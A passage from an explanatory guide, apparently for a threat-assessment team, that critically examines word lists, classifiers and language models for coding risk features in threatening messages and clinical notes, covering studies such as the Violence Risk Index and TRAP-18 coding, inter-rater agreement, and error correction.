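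In another comparison, 789 people each wrote two texts, one about whatever was on their mind and one abusing a politician they disliked. The everyday texts contained more words for paranoia, grievance, frustration, desperation and fixation than the abusive ones. A team that ranked incoming letters by their "grievance" score could therefore put a worried constituent above an abusive one. Van der Vegt and colleagues warn against treating a high score in any one category as a risk factor.

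Word lists have the great advantage that anyone can inspect them. If the weapons count looks too high, the team can quickly see that "shot" came from a message about a flu jab. Word lists work well for topics with their own vocabulary, such as firearms, but badly when the meaning depends on who does what to whom, because "I am bringing the rifle" and "the police took the rifle" produce the same count.

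### Classifiers trained on labelled text

To build a classifier, people label example texts according to whether they contain the feature, and a program works out which combination of words, grammar or other measurements best separates the two groups. This removes the need to think of the right words in advance, but people have to label hundreds or thousands of texts, and the classifier will reproduce their labelling mistakes.

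Around 2019, researchers in the United States were training classifiers to help analysts find behavioural signs of radicalisation in notes and reports written by analysts and investigators. These records were mostly free text, scattered across separate databases, and there were far too many for anyone to assess each person's risk by hand. A more modest aim was to speed up the coding of biographies for a research database of violent extremists. Used like this, a classifier points to a passage, which the analyst can read and reject.

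The label can also describe the author instead of the text, and then nobody can check it by reading the text. Van der Vegt and colleagues trained a classifier to tell terrorists' excerpts from ordinary posts. Using the Grievance Dictionary and LIWC together, it was 99% accurate and caught 98% of the excerpts, but its precision was only 43%. The excerpts made up less than 1% of the texts in the full collection, so even a 1% false alarm rate produced more false alarms than correct detections.

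The classifier did much worse on new material. The researchers tested it on 500 posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and 500 ordinary forum posts. With the Grievance Dictionary alone, it flagged every Stormfront post and 90% of the ordinary ones. With both dictionaries, it flagged only 6% of the Stormfront posts. Overall accuracy was close to chance in both cases. The classifier relied on words about soldiers and weapons, which are common in the manifestos but much rarer on the forum. The researchers advise against using the dictionary to classify texts from a setting other than the one the classifier was trained on.

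Another experiment with the same 789 writers shows that a real statistical relationship may have little practical use. In *Too good to be true?*, Van der Vegt, Kleinberg and Gill (2020) tried to infer each writer's personality, age and gender from the text. Some personality traits correlated with certain kinds of words, but no correlation exceeded 0.20. A model given only the length of the text often predicted personality better than models given much more information. The best model for the abusive texts identified the writer's gender correctly 70% of the time, but always answering "male" would have been correct 64% of the time. A profile of this kind would have been almost useless if the letters to the member had been anonymous.

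### Language models with a coding guide

A language model can work directly from the written definition. The team gives it the guide, including the near misses, and asks whether each message meets the definition and which words show it. The model can tell whether "dog" means the man's pet or an insult, which a word list cannot do. Researchers have used language models to code the indicators of the TRAP-18. Because the model relies on the guide instead of a word list or labels, changing one sentence of the guide can alter every count.

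Wright, An and Ahn (2025), in *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)*, tried several techniques for measuring a difficult concept, identity fusion, which is a bond with a group so strong that a person's own identity merges with the group's. Psychologists normally measure it with a questionnaire of seven statements, such as "I am one with my country", that people rate from 1 to 7. Wright and colleagues had essays by 871 people about their country, religion or university, together with each writer's questionnaire score. They tried to predict from each essay whether the writer's score was low, medium or high.

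Their own measure, CLIFS, uses a language model to fill gaps. The program blanks out each mention of the group, and the model estimates how probable "I", "me" or "myself" would be in its place. Then the program blanks out "I" and "me", and the model estimates how probable words for the group would be. If the writer treats self and group as interchangeable, both sets of probabilities should be high. For each direction, the program adds up the square roots of the probabilities at each gap and averages the totals over all the gaps. If S₁ and S₂ are the two averages, then:

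fusion = 2 × S₁ × S₂ / (S₁ + S₂)

The result is high only if both averages are high. Another measure uses words for family members, since people who are fused with a group often talk about it as kin. All these numbers go into a classifier along with older word counts and the outputs of two other language models.

Wright and colleagues report their results as F1, which combines precision and recall (1 is perfect). Always answering "medium" scored 0.26, and CLIFS scored 0.66. Two general-purpose language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1, scored between 0.56 and 0.62 when given a definition of fusion, a description of each level and some similar essays with the right answers.

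The ranking changed on a separate set of 97 essays about universities. The two general models each scored 0.59, while CLIFS scored between 0.43 and 0.56, depending on the version and training data. A research assistant who knew the theory scored 0.46. The test does not establish that CLIFS performs better than human readers, because its uncertainty range overlaps with the assistant's and one assistant does not represent human readers in general.

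GPT-4o and R1 are now well behind the best models, so these scores probably understate what a current model could do. The more useful result for the team is that GPT-4o's score when working from a handful of examples fell from 0.58 to 0.43 after the researchers added machine-made essays to the pool of examples. The examples in a coding guide therefore need as much care as the definition.

### The Violence Risk Index

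All three techniques can be used for measurement alone. The Violence Risk Index, which began as a set of word lists, also produces a judgement of risk.

Its markers come from the 2022 study by Ebner and colleagues, who read 15 manifestos totalling more than 4,000 pages. Nine were by people who went on to commit or help plan extreme violence, including Anders Breivik and Adolf Hitler. Three were by writers the researchers class as extreme but non-violent, including Marx and Engels, and three were by the moderates Martin Luther King, Simone de Beauvoir and Greta Thunberg. The lead author recorded which of 13 narratives each text contained. Language that treats the in-group as family, which the researchers take as a sign of fusion, appeared in eight of the nine texts by violent writers and none of the other six. Dehumanising language appeared in six of the nine and none of the others.

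Ebner and colleagues left out any narrative that did not occur in at least four of the violent texts, so the list was bound to fit the attackers' texts and a clear contrast was more likely. The contrast also depends on interpretation. King called white people "our brothers", but the researchers did not count this as fusion because he was speaking of all humanity. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, one of the non-violent extremists, wrote of a brotherhood of Islam as well as a brotherhood of humanity, and they did not count that as fusion either. These readings may be sound, but a search for the word "brother" could not distinguish these uses from fusion.

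Ebner, Kavanagh and Whitehouse (2023), in *Assessing Violence Risk among Far-Right Extremists*, turned twelve of the narratives into search terms and ran them on messages from six online groups. They kept the terms broad to miss as little as possible, so the searches also returned conversations about real animals and real brothers. They reviewed samples by hand to remove false matches and calculated the share of messages that contained each marker.

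The index weights the markers in three sets. This is the calculation for Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum with links to terrorist groups:

| Markers | Weight | Average share of messages | Points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fusion, dehumanisation, justifying violence, calls to violence | 0.54 | 0.945% | 51.0 |
| Slurs, demonisation, belief that nothing else will work | 0.25 | 1.233% | 30.8 |
| Existential threat, conspiracy, inevitable war, martyrdom, violent role models | 0.21 | 0.276% | 5.8 |
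| **Index** | | | **88** |

Each weight is the average of two numbers. One is the set's share of the twelve markers. The other is a score the researchers assigned for how clearly the set separated the violent manifestos from the rest, which was 0.75, 0.25 and 0 for the three sets. The first set has four of the twelve markers, so its weight is the average of 0.33 and 0.75, or 0.54. The five markers in the last row did not separate the manifestos to a statistically significant degree, but they still carry 21% of the weight. The researchers kept them because earlier studies suggest they matter.

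Three chat servers with far-right members came next. Charlottesville 2.0, which organisers of the violent 2017 rally had used, scored 36, Anticom scored 28 and The Right Server scored 18. A football forum scored 4 and a Mormon forum 1. This order fits what the researchers knew about each group's involvement in violence, but they compared only six groups and did not test the differences statistically.

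An index of 88 means that the weighted average share of messages containing a marker was 0.88%. It is not a probability. Iron March supplied 1,164 messages, so its fusion figure of 0.86% is based on about ten of them.

The published percentages show that slurs contribute about 21 of Charlottesville's 36 points and 17.5 of Anticom's 28. Slurs have a modest weight, but they contribute the most because the formula averages raw percentages and they are far more common than any other marker. Fusion, which is central to the theory, contributes less than 2 points to Anticom's score. It was more common among the football fans (0.14% of messages) than in Anticom (0.11%).

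If slurs were not counted, the six groups would stay in the same order, but Iron March would drop from "very high" to "high", Charlottesville from "high" to "medium" and The Right Server from "medium" to "low". The categories are loose in any case, since Anticom is labelled "high" with a score of 28, although that category officially starts at 30.

Counting the messages that contain a slur is measurement, but deciding how much a slur should count compared with a call to violence, or whether "high" should begin at 30, is a judgement about risk. Once those judgements are in the formula, the machine is combining the measurements as well as making them. The team could ask for only the twelve percentages. If it also wants the total, it needs the kind of evidence it would demand for any other formula.

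Ebner and colleagues propose the index as a first filter to help intelligence agencies and technology companies decide which groups to investigate, and they say it cannot replace human investigation. They have tested it only on groups, so there is no basis for using it to score an individual.

### A gain of 240%, measured against what?

Wright and colleagues replaced the index's fusion list with CLIFS and reported that this improved violence risk assessment by more than 240%. For the test, they cut the same 15 manifestos into passages of about 300 words and took 657 passages each from the violent, extreme and moderate manifestos. The program had to classify each passage by the type of manifesto it came from.

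| Method | F1 |
|---|---:|
| Giving the same answer every time | 0.18 |
| Original index, without manual removal of false matches | 0.18 |
| Classifier trained on the index's markers | 0.53 |
| The same, with CLIFS in place of the fusion list | 0.62 |

The 240% is the rise in score from 0.18 to 0.62. Most of it came from training a classifier on the existing markers, which alone raised the score to 0.53. Replacing the fusion list as well raised it by about 17%, from 0.53 to 0.62. Wright and colleagues reasonably left out the manual step, because nobody can clean millions of messages by hand. But the baseline index therefore lacked a step that its designers considered necessary, and it did no better than a program that ignored the text.

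The task was also quite different from risk assessment, because programs had to identify the category of the manifesto a passage came from, not predict anyone's later conduct. Passages from one manifesto could appear in both the training and the test material, so a program could score well by recognising an author's style. De Beauvoir's book has 978 pages, while the texts by King and Thunberg have three each, so almost all the "moderate" passages must have come from de Beauvoir.

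In the same paper, scores from the fusion list had practically no correlation with the questionnaire across the 871 essays (−0.02). This result is less prominent but more damaging to the index. Essays about a university are very different from neo-Nazi chat, and the list may do better on the chat, especially after manual cleaning, but it failed a direct test of whether it measures fusion.

The programme has since moved on to heads of state. In *Mapping threats from terrorists and tyrants* (February 2026), Ebner and Whitehouse describe a pilot study of 700,000 words from twenty leaders, including Stalin, Pinochet and Milošević. They expect narcissistic leaders to attack particular opponents, leaders fused with their group to commit mass violence, and leaders who are both to commit genocide. Software searches for the markers, people review the matches, and an AI system reviews them again. Ebner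 and Whitehouse report statistically significant patterns that give their hypotheses initial support, but had yet to publish the full results. They are expanding the collection to more than 120 leaders, including Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un.

The pilot has a better comparison group than the manifesto study because it includes authoritarian leaders who had the means and opportunity to use systematic violence but did not do so. Threat assessors have no equivalent comparison group for people who write to politicians.

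### The people who wrote similar things and did nothing

To find out whether a feature signals danger, researchers need to compare texts by attackers with texts by people who wrote in the same way but did not attack. They have a small number of texts by attackers. Texts by similar writers who are known not to have attacked are very rare, because researchers usually cannot tell from a forum what its members did offline.

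Studies that compare manifestos with blogs, or with de Beauvoir's writing, may find differences that come from the subject matter. Van der Vegt and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't hard to tell a manifesto about planning an attack from a blog post about a hobby.

A little arithmetic shows why the comparison matters so much. The odds that a writer will attack change like this when an assessor finds a feature:

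odds after = odds before × (share of attackers with the feature ÷ share of similar non-attackers with it)

Suppose that one in 1,000 people who write angry letters later attacks someone, and that eight in nine attackers describe their group as family, the same rate as in the manifestos. If 5% of harmless writers also do so, finding such language raises the chance of an attack from 0.1% to about 1.7%. If 80% of them do, the chance rises only to 0.11%. The manifestos give a rough figure for how often attackers use this language, but hardly anyone has data on how often harmless writers do.

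The feature might even be more common among non-violent extremists. Ebner and colleagues describe a study by the criminologist Ryan Scrivens of posts on Stormfront, in which non-violent extremists posted more than violent ones about ideology, personal grievances and mobilising for violence. The study covered only one forum, and according to CREST the researchers relied on a former extremist to identify who was violent. If the pattern is general, counting posts about mobilising for violence would direct investigators towards the non-violent extremists.

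Without this comparison, no one can show that a feature raises the risk, say how many points it should add to a score, or treat its absence as reassuring. The feature may still be worth measuring for other reasons. The team wants to know about the rifle because it affects what the man could do and how an officer should approach the house, whether or not people who mention rifles are more likely to attack.

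Police files are probably the best source of the missing texts. The researchers writing for CREST expect them to contain many messages that once looked threatening, some of which led to violence and most of which did not. The files would need careful handling, since they include only people who worried somebody, and police visits may have changed some of the outcomes. Van der Vegt and colleagues also suggest experiments in which some participants make threats they intend to carry out and others bluff. Researchers would then know each writer's intentions for certain, though a threat made in a laboratory has little in common with one made over a real grievance, such as a lost pension.

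### Accepting or rejecting a proposed feature

For each feature that someone proposes, the team can ask:

1. **Can someone write the definition down, with near misses?** If "menacing tone" has no agreed examples, leave it out until it does.
2. **What would the team do differently if it found the feature?** A guess at the writer's personality changes nothing about Friday's meeting.
3. **Does the technique suit the feature?** Use a word list for things with their own vocabulary. A classifier needs plenty of labelled examples from the same kind of text. If the meaning depends on context, use a language model with a coding guide.
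4. **Where did the words or examples come from?** If they came from manifestos, try them on letters to politicians before relying on them.
5. **How often does ordinary post set it off?** Run it on a few hundred harmless letters to the same office. Reject it if it turns up as often there as in the worrying ones.
6. **Whose normal speech would it flag?** Mormons and Muslims on the forums that Ebner and colleagues studied called one another brothers and sisters, so a count of family words could mark people out for their religion.
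7. **Can the assessor see the words behind every count?** If not, nobody can correct a false match.
8. **Who was the comparison group?** If it did not include similar people who never attacked, the feature can describe the file but should not add points to a risk score.
9. **Does it already contain weights or a cut-off?** If so, it is a combination. Ask for the separate measurements.

The feature "asks where the member will be, or which door the member uses" does well on most of these questions. It has a clear definition, the team would act on it at once, and an assessor can read every match. It fails the eighth question, like nearly everything else in this field, so the team should report it as a fact about the messages and leave it out of any score. A "fixation" score from the Grievance Dictionary fails the fifth question as well, because everyday writing contained more fixation words than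 abuse did.

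## Checking that the machine measures correctly

The team has decided to count the messages in which the man asks where the member will be or which door the member uses. Software working from this definition could still miss a question disguised as a remark ("I suppose you'll slip out the back again") or flag one about the office's opening hours. To find out how often this happens, people have to code some of the same messages and compare their answers with the software's. The order of the work matters:

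1. Write the coding rules, including near misses, before anyone sees the software's answers.
2. Have at least two trained people code the same sample independently.
3. Measure how well they agree. If they agree poorly, rewrite the rules and try again on fresh messages.
4. Settle the remaining disagreements by discussion, then compare the software with the settled answers.
5. Run the software several times on the same sample and note which answers change.
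6. Sort the errors by type, and by the group of people who wrote the text or appear in it.

The third step is needed even when a team is in a hurry and wants to skip it. If two assessors cannot agree on what counts as asking about the member's movements, nobody can say whether the software got it wrong.

### Eighteen indicators, one case

Acklin and colleagues took most of these steps with the TRAP-18 (Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol), an instrument for assessing people who may carry out an ideologically motivated attack alone. Eight of its eighteen indicators are warning behaviours, recent conduct that suggests an attack may be close, such as fixation, a direct threat or "leakage" (telling a third party about an intention to do harm). The other ten are background characteristics, such as a personal grievance or a history of criminal violence.

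The case was real, with identifying details disguised. The man had a severe paranoid psychosis and personal grievances, and had sent emails to various targets. A forensic psychologist and a linguist, both experienced with the TRAP-18, coded the file independently. OpenAI's GPT-4o coded the same file using a 2,430-word teaching guide. The guide was necessary because, in an earlier trial without one, the model described the instrument but got the indicators wrong.

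All three coders judged that fixation, leakage and a direct threat were present and that the other five warning behaviours were absent. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only eight answers. A coder who matched the experts 90% of the time would still have a 43% chance of matching them on all eight.

They agreed less on the background characteristics. The last column shows how often the model coded each one as present when the researchers later repeated the exercise five times.

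| Background characteristic | Psychologist | Linguist | GPT-4o | Five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Personal grievance and moral outrage | Present | Present | Present | 5 |
| Framed by an ideology | Absent | Absent | Absent | 1 |
| Failure to affiliate with a group | Absent | Absent | Present | 5 |
| Dependence on a virtual community | Absent | Present | Absent | 3 |
| Thwarted occupational goals | Present | Present | Present | 5 |
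| Changes in thinking and emotion | Absent | Absent | Present | 5 |
| Failure of intimate pair bond | Present | Absent | Present | 5 |
| Mental disorder | Present | Present | Present | 5 |
| Greater creativity and innovation | Absent | Absent | Absent | 0 |
| History of criminal violence | Absent | Absent | Absent | 1 |

The two experts disagreed about definitions more than about facts. The linguist counted the man's emails and social media posts as dependence on a virtual community, but the psychologist did not, because the communication went only one way. The man had also married four times, which one expert could read as a failure to form lasting bonds and the other as evidence that he formed them.

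### Working out kappa

The experts agreed on eight of the ten characteristics, or 80%, but two people who coded at random would also agree on some. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each expert marked four characteristics as present and six as absent. If they had placed those marks at random, the probability of both marking a given characteristic present would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the probability of both marking it absent would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Chance agreement is therefore 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.58, which means the experts achieved 58% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

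GPT-4o also agreed with the psychologist on eight of the ten characteristics. It marked six as present instead of four, which lowers chance agreement to 0.48 and raises kappa to 0.62. On the scale Acklin and colleagues use, 0.58 is "moderate" and 0.62 is "substantial", so the same number of matches can get different labels.

The choice of expert makes a much larger difference. Acklin and colleagues treated the psychologist's codes as correct. The model matched the linguist's codes on only six of the ten characteristics, with a kappa of 0.23. With one case and two experts, we cannot tell which figure better describes the model. Ten items are also very few for calculating kappa. The usual rough formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 1 for the experts' own kappa of 0.58.

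Human agreement on the TRAP-18 has varied widely in other studies too. Acklin and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Meloy and others of terrorists in Europe, which found an average kappa of 0.895, and a 2023 study by Vargen and Challacombe, which found reliability from 0.20 to 0.63 on a related measure. Vargen and Challacombe recommended that coders reach a consensus. If experts reach only 0.5 on an indicator, the software may score poorly because the indicator is poorly defined.

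The team will need kappa because the features it cares about are rare. Suppose two assessors each mark 60 of the 6,000 messages as asking about the member's movements, but only 30 are the same messages. They agree on 99% of the file, but on only half of the messages each of them marked. Kappa is 0.49, which reflects this disagreement much better than the 99% does. For ratings with an order, such as the HCR-20's 0, 1 and 2, weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores* (2026) uses weighted kappa to compare language models with three psychiatrists who each rated 77 clinical notes.

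### The same file, five more times

Software can give different answers to the same question. When Acklin and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same file, guide and instructions five more times, the codes changed for three of the eight warning behaviours and three of the ten background characteristics. One run missed the fixation, and another recorded a history of criminal violence that no other run in the series found. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two coders, was 0.69 for the warning behaviours and 0.67 for the background characteristics. Only two of the five runs matched the experts on every warning behaviour, as the original run had.

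The researchers had tried to prevent this by asking in their prompt for a "temperature" of 0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, but a prompt does not change it. A programmer has to set it in the software that runs the model, and even then some variation can remain.

An assessor can take the majority answer from several runs and treat a split, such as the three-to-two result on virtual community, as a sign that a person should check the item. But repeated runs don't reveal errors the model makes every time. In all five runs, the model coded "failure to affiliate" and "changes in thinking and emotion" as present, while both experts coded them as absent. An assessor who relied only on agreement between runs would have counted those two answers among the most reliable.

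Acklin and colleagues suspected that the model had miscoded "failure to affiliate" because of its negative wording, so they changed it to "rejection by" a group and ran the case again. The model's answer for that item now matched the experts', but its code for virtual community changed to "unknown" and its code for criminal violence to "present", so kappa with the psychologist fell from 0.62 to 0.48. They conclude that the clearer wording improved accuracy. It may have done so for that item, but a single run with each wording is not enough to separate the effect of the change from normal variation between runs.

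One case is weak evidence, and this one was unusual for the TRAP-18 because the man had no ideology apart from some conspiracy theories. Both experts co-wrote the study, and another co-author, J. Reid Meloy, owns the instrument and earns income from it. GPT-4o is several generations old, so a team that wants to rely on a current model has to test that model on its own cases.

*AI-Enabled Forensic Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a follow-up prototype that codes the TRAP-18 indicators, writes a justification for each, estimates a probability and drafts a formulation of the risk. The paper reports high consistency with human raters on the warning behaviours and strong agreement between workflows that use several models. Agreement on the indicators does not validate the probability estimate or the formulation, which would need separate tests.

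### Consistent and wrong

A larger experiment shows how much consistency and correctness can differ. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used 100 transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis text service for young people. Four counsellors rated each transcript on a 16-item scale of suicide risk factors. The language model Mixtral-8x7B rated the same items 30 times under each of nine combinations of instructions and temperature.

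With the temperature at 0 and no worked examples in its instructions, the model was perfectly consistent about which cases it rated as very high risk, but it found only 6% of the cases that the counsellors had placed in that group. Adding examples raised the figure to 31%, with almost no loss of consistency.

The model's agreement with the counsellors varied by item. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was between 0.91 and 0.97 for whether the person heard voices, but between 0.24 and 0.42 for hopelessness. The counsellors also found hopelessness hard, with an alpha of 0.62 among themselves. But they agreed closely about social withdrawal (0.92), on which the model did only a little better than chance. The model's errors therefore can't all be explained by items that people also find hard.

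Mixtral is an old, small model, and the software gave it only the five extracts that seemed most relevant to each question. Some misses may therefore have occurred because the search left out the evidence, rather than because the model misread it. In at least one case, though, the model had the evidence and still gave the wrong answer. Its output included the patient's confirmation of a plan for suicide, followed by the conclusion that there was no explicit suicidal ideation.

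If a second model serves as the second coder, its agreement with the first may only reflect a tendency they share. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, Farber (2025) had three criminologists and three AI models rate ten invented offenders using the framework of the HCR-20. The models agreed with one another more than the criminologists did (0.79 against 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also gave higher risk ratings, averaging 3.4 out of 5 against 2.8, and put more weight on past violence. Because invented offenders have no later conduct, nobody can tell which group was more accurate. The models also worked without the HCR-20 manual, and some of the published figures cannot be right, such as 15% of the criminologists' 30 ratings, which would be four and a half ratings.

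More recent tests have produced better results overall. Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet case descriptions based on people's own experiences. The models were highly accurate at detecting the type of risk, although they did worse on suicidality than on partner violence. Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, tested 11 models on transcripts of psychiatric interviews. Some identified people at high risk of psychosis with about 80% accuracy, as Bowthorpe (2026) reports in *AI could speed up psychosis assessment process, says study*. Accuracy is hard to interpret without the base rate, and Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping a clinician involved.

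### Who did what to whom

Mental health records allow larger tests than the TRAP-18 case, but their language is harder for a machine to interpret. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* (2026) points out that clinicians often describe risk indirectly or record that it is absent. A program that searches for the word "violence" will therefore find it in the notes of many patients who are not violent.

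Botelle, Bhavsar and colleagues (2022), in *Can natural language processing models extract and classify instances of interpersonal violence*, built a classifier for the records of a large mental health trust in South London. They searched for 17 keywords, such as "hit" and "abused", and extracted 3,771 fragments, each with 300 characters on either side of the keyword. Two medical students coded the fragments, and a weekly meeting settled disagreements and refined the rules. On the fragments both students coded, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.60 to 0.85, depending on the label.

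The students first decided whether the fragment affirmed violence, negated it ("No violence or aggression noted") or used the word in another sense, as in a note about a patient's interest in violence and Nazism. If it affirmed violence, they recorded whether the patient was the perpetrator, the victim or a witness, and whether the violence was physical, sexual or domestic. The researchers trained the classifier on these codes and tested it on fragments held back from training. Precision ranged from 89% to 98% and recall from 89% to 97%, and the perpetrator label scored lowest on both. Only 53 fragments described a patient who had witnessed violence, too few to train on.

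The classifier labelled patients as perpetrators too often and as victims too rarely, which an overall accuracy figure would not show. It wrongly labelled the patient as the perpetrator in 35 fragments and missed 12 real cases. It wrongly labelled the patient as a victim in 5 fragments and missed 40 real cases. These counts include text that the classifier was trained on, so the true error rates are higher. The direction of the errors is worrying because staff who relied on the output would see slightly too many patients as violent and too few as victims.

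The system also ignores when the violence happened, so a fight at school and an assault last week get the same code. It can only find violence in text that contains one of its keywords, which did not cover stalking, for example. Recall among fragments with a keyword therefore does not measure recall over a whole collection. *The association between older adult abuse and emergency department attendance* (2026) describes an updated version that adds psychological and financial abuse and draws on 6,500 pieces of text, with a tenth set aside for blind testing.

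In *Identifying Predictors of Suicide in Severe Mental Illness* (2020), Senior, Burghart and colleagues at Oxford tried to extract the information needed for OxMIS, a formula that uses 17 facts about a patient to estimate their risk of suicide within a year. Eight of the facts, such as age and diagnosis, were already in structured fields. For the other nine, the researchers trained a program to find relevant passages in clinicians' notes.

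| Concept | Passages in the test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medication | 719 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Self-harm | 90 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Violence | 80 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Drug or alcohol disorder | 28 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Suicide, including a parent's | 12 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| All eight concepts | 1,055 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The overall figures look fairly good mainly because two thirds of the passages were about medication, which has its own vocabulary. With medication excluded, precision falls to 0.63 and recall to 0.78. A team buying software should therefore ask for results on each feature it plans to use.

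Family history was especially difficult. The OxMIS score depends partly on whether a parent had a drug or alcohol disorder, but a clinician may write only that the father "had problems with drug use". The program also has to distinguish the father's problems from the patient's. Senior and colleagues suggest using the software to code the obvious passages and sending uncertain ones to a person.

### Errors peculiar to text

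The same confusions can occur in the 6,000 messages, along with others that are less common in clinical notes:

| Source of error | What is in the messages | What the software may report |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "I would never bring the rifle to your office" | A threat with a rifle |
| Wrong person | "My brother sold his rifle" | The man owns a rifle |
| Quotation | A pasted news report about a shooting | A threat by the man |
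| Fiction | Song lyrics about revenge | A plan for revenge |
| Copied text | A reply with the earlier email underneath | Two threats instead of one |
| Invented evidence | Nothing relevant | A quotation that he never wrote |

Quoted or fictional violence is not always harmless. A man who sends song lyrics about revenge to an official may mean them, so the coding guide should give such material a separate code instead of having the software ignore it.

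Copied text distorts counts more than any single misreading does. If a clinician pastes last year's risk summary into each new note, one assault in 2014 can appear thirty times, and a program that counts mentions will make the patient look persistently violent. The team can have a program remove the repeated text before counting, or count incidents instead of mentions. Botelle and colleagues similarly note that their own system finds references to violence but cannot measure how much violence patients experience.

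Language models can also invent evidence. If the model has to give the exact words and message number behind each finding, an ordinary program can check that the words appear in that message. A match shows that the quotation is real, but not that the model interpreted it correctly. Models can also invent rules. In one transcript that Thomas and colleagues examined, the model noted frequent and intense suicidal thoughts but did not count them as ideation because there was no plan or intent, although the scale required neither. Someone has to read a sample of the explanations to find errors of this kind.

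### Groups of people, and bias already in the record

An average error rate can hide much worse results for some people. Thomas and colleagues tested only female users aged 14 or over, so their figures don't cover boys. Software developed on the records of working-age adults may not transfer to schoolchildren, because clinicians write about them differently. *Reviewing a Decade of Research Into Suicide and Related Behaviour* (Bittar, Velupillai and colleagues, 2020) concludes that developers must validate such software in each group.

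Unequal error rates can make two groups look different when they are not. Suppose that 4% of messages from each group are threatening, and that the software finds 80% of those messages in both groups. If it wrongly flags 3% of harmless messages from the first group and 8% from the second, perhaps because it handles the second group's dialect badly, it will flag 6.1% of the first group's messages and 10.9% of the second's. To detect this, the team needs enough coded messages from each group, including harmless ones.

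All these checks compare the software with people who read the same text, so they cannot reveal problems in the text itself. Suppose two patients have a history of violence, but a clinician asked only one of them about it. Two careful coders and a perfect program would all record a history of violence only for the patient who was asked. Senior and colleagues warn that their information about parents depends on what a clinician happened to ask and wrote down clearly.

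Such gaps can follow a pattern. Bittar and colleagues describe research on patients in South London who had died by suicide. Those with diagnoses other than schizophrenia and related disorders were much less likely to have had a full risk assessment, although hopelessness, suicidal thoughts and other key risk factors were more common among them. Software that read only completed assessment forms would have found less about these patients than about the others. Police files may have the opposite problem, since a man whom officers visit often will have a thicker file than an equally dangerous man they do not visit.

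Wording can carry bias too. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (2026) reports 97.2% accuracy for a model trained to find stigmatising language in intensive care notes. The model also found stigmatising notes that the human coders had missed, which is a good reason to re-read the text whenever software and coders disagree, rather than assume the software is wrong. Flagging a loaded phrase can warn the assessor, but the team needs another source, such as hospital or court records or the person concerned, to learn what a fairer note would have said.

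### Correcting the count

Once the team knows how often the software errs, it can correct the totals. Suppose the software flags 6% of the 6,000 messages for a feature, and that testing has shown a recall of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 3%, meaning that it flags 3% of messages without the feature. The flagged messages are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

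Rearranging gives:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.06 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03), or about 3.9%. The software flagged 360 messages, but only about 234 of all the messages have the feature. It found about 187 of those, missed about 47, and wrongly flagged about 173 others.

The correction depends on accurate error rates, and for a rare feature the false alarm rate matters most. If the team estimated the 3% from 6 false alarms among 200 harmless messages, the real rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. The true share could then be as high as 6% or as low as zero. If the team coded 2,000 harmless messages and found 60 false alarms, the false alarm rate would probably be between about 2.3% and 3.8%, which puts the true share between roughly 3% and 5%. Coding that many messages is tedious but may be worth it if the count will influence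 a decision.

Error rates can also change within a file. If the man switched from emails to voicemails in the tenth month, and the voicemail transcripts are full of mistakes, an apparent fall in threats may only reflect lower recall. The team would have to test emails and voicemails separately and correct each total with its own error rates before reporting any trend.

A corrected total does not show which messages make it up. The team can remove the false alarms by reading the 360 flagged messages, but the 47 that the software missed are somewhere among the 5,640 it did not flag.

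## Searching a large collection and estimating what was missed

The team cannot weigh the 47 missed messages without first finding them, and reading all 5,640 unflagged messages to do so would leave little reason to use the software. Lawyers have struggled with this problem for decades. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other's requests, and a large company may have millions to search. Many firms now use technology-assisted review, in which software learns from lawyers' decisions about some documents and ranks or sorts the rest. Their opponents have good reason to ask what the software missed, so lawyers have had to develop ways of answering.

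### Searching by keyword

In a keyword search, someone chooses words, a program returns every document that contains them, and people read the results. The method is fast and anyone can repeat it, but it fails when a writer uses words the searcher didn't think of. In a 1985 experiment, David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers search about 40,000 documents for a lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but on average they had found about 20%. Some of the people involved in the accident at issue had written "event", "incident" or "situation" instead of "accident".

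Common words, by contrast, return too many results. *Performance Evaluation of a Natural Language Processing approach* (Banerveld, Le-Khac and Kechadi, 2016) describes fraud investigators who start with single keywords, which usually produce long lists of results. Combining three words narrows the list, but the researchers tested this on five pieces of evidence that the investigators already had, and it is much easier to choose the right words for a document one has already read.

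The team could search the 6,000 messages for "door", "entrance" and "exit". The search would find the question about the side door, along with any complaints about doors slammed in the man's face, but it would miss "I suppose you'll slip out the back again".

### Software that learns from the reader

With one-off training, the reader teaches the software by example, and the teaching then stops:

1. Lawyers mark a sample of documents as relevant or not.
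2. The software learns which words and other features distinguish the two groups.
3. It scores every remaining document.
4. The lawyers choose a cut-off and read the documents that score above it.

Rare material makes the first step difficult. Over six years, investigators in the fraud case that Banerveld and colleagues used had found 2,718 pieces of evidence among 2,144,254 texts, or about 0.13%. A random training sample of 2,000 texts would contain two or three of them, far too few to learn from.

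Continuous active learning avoids this by choosing the examples as it goes:

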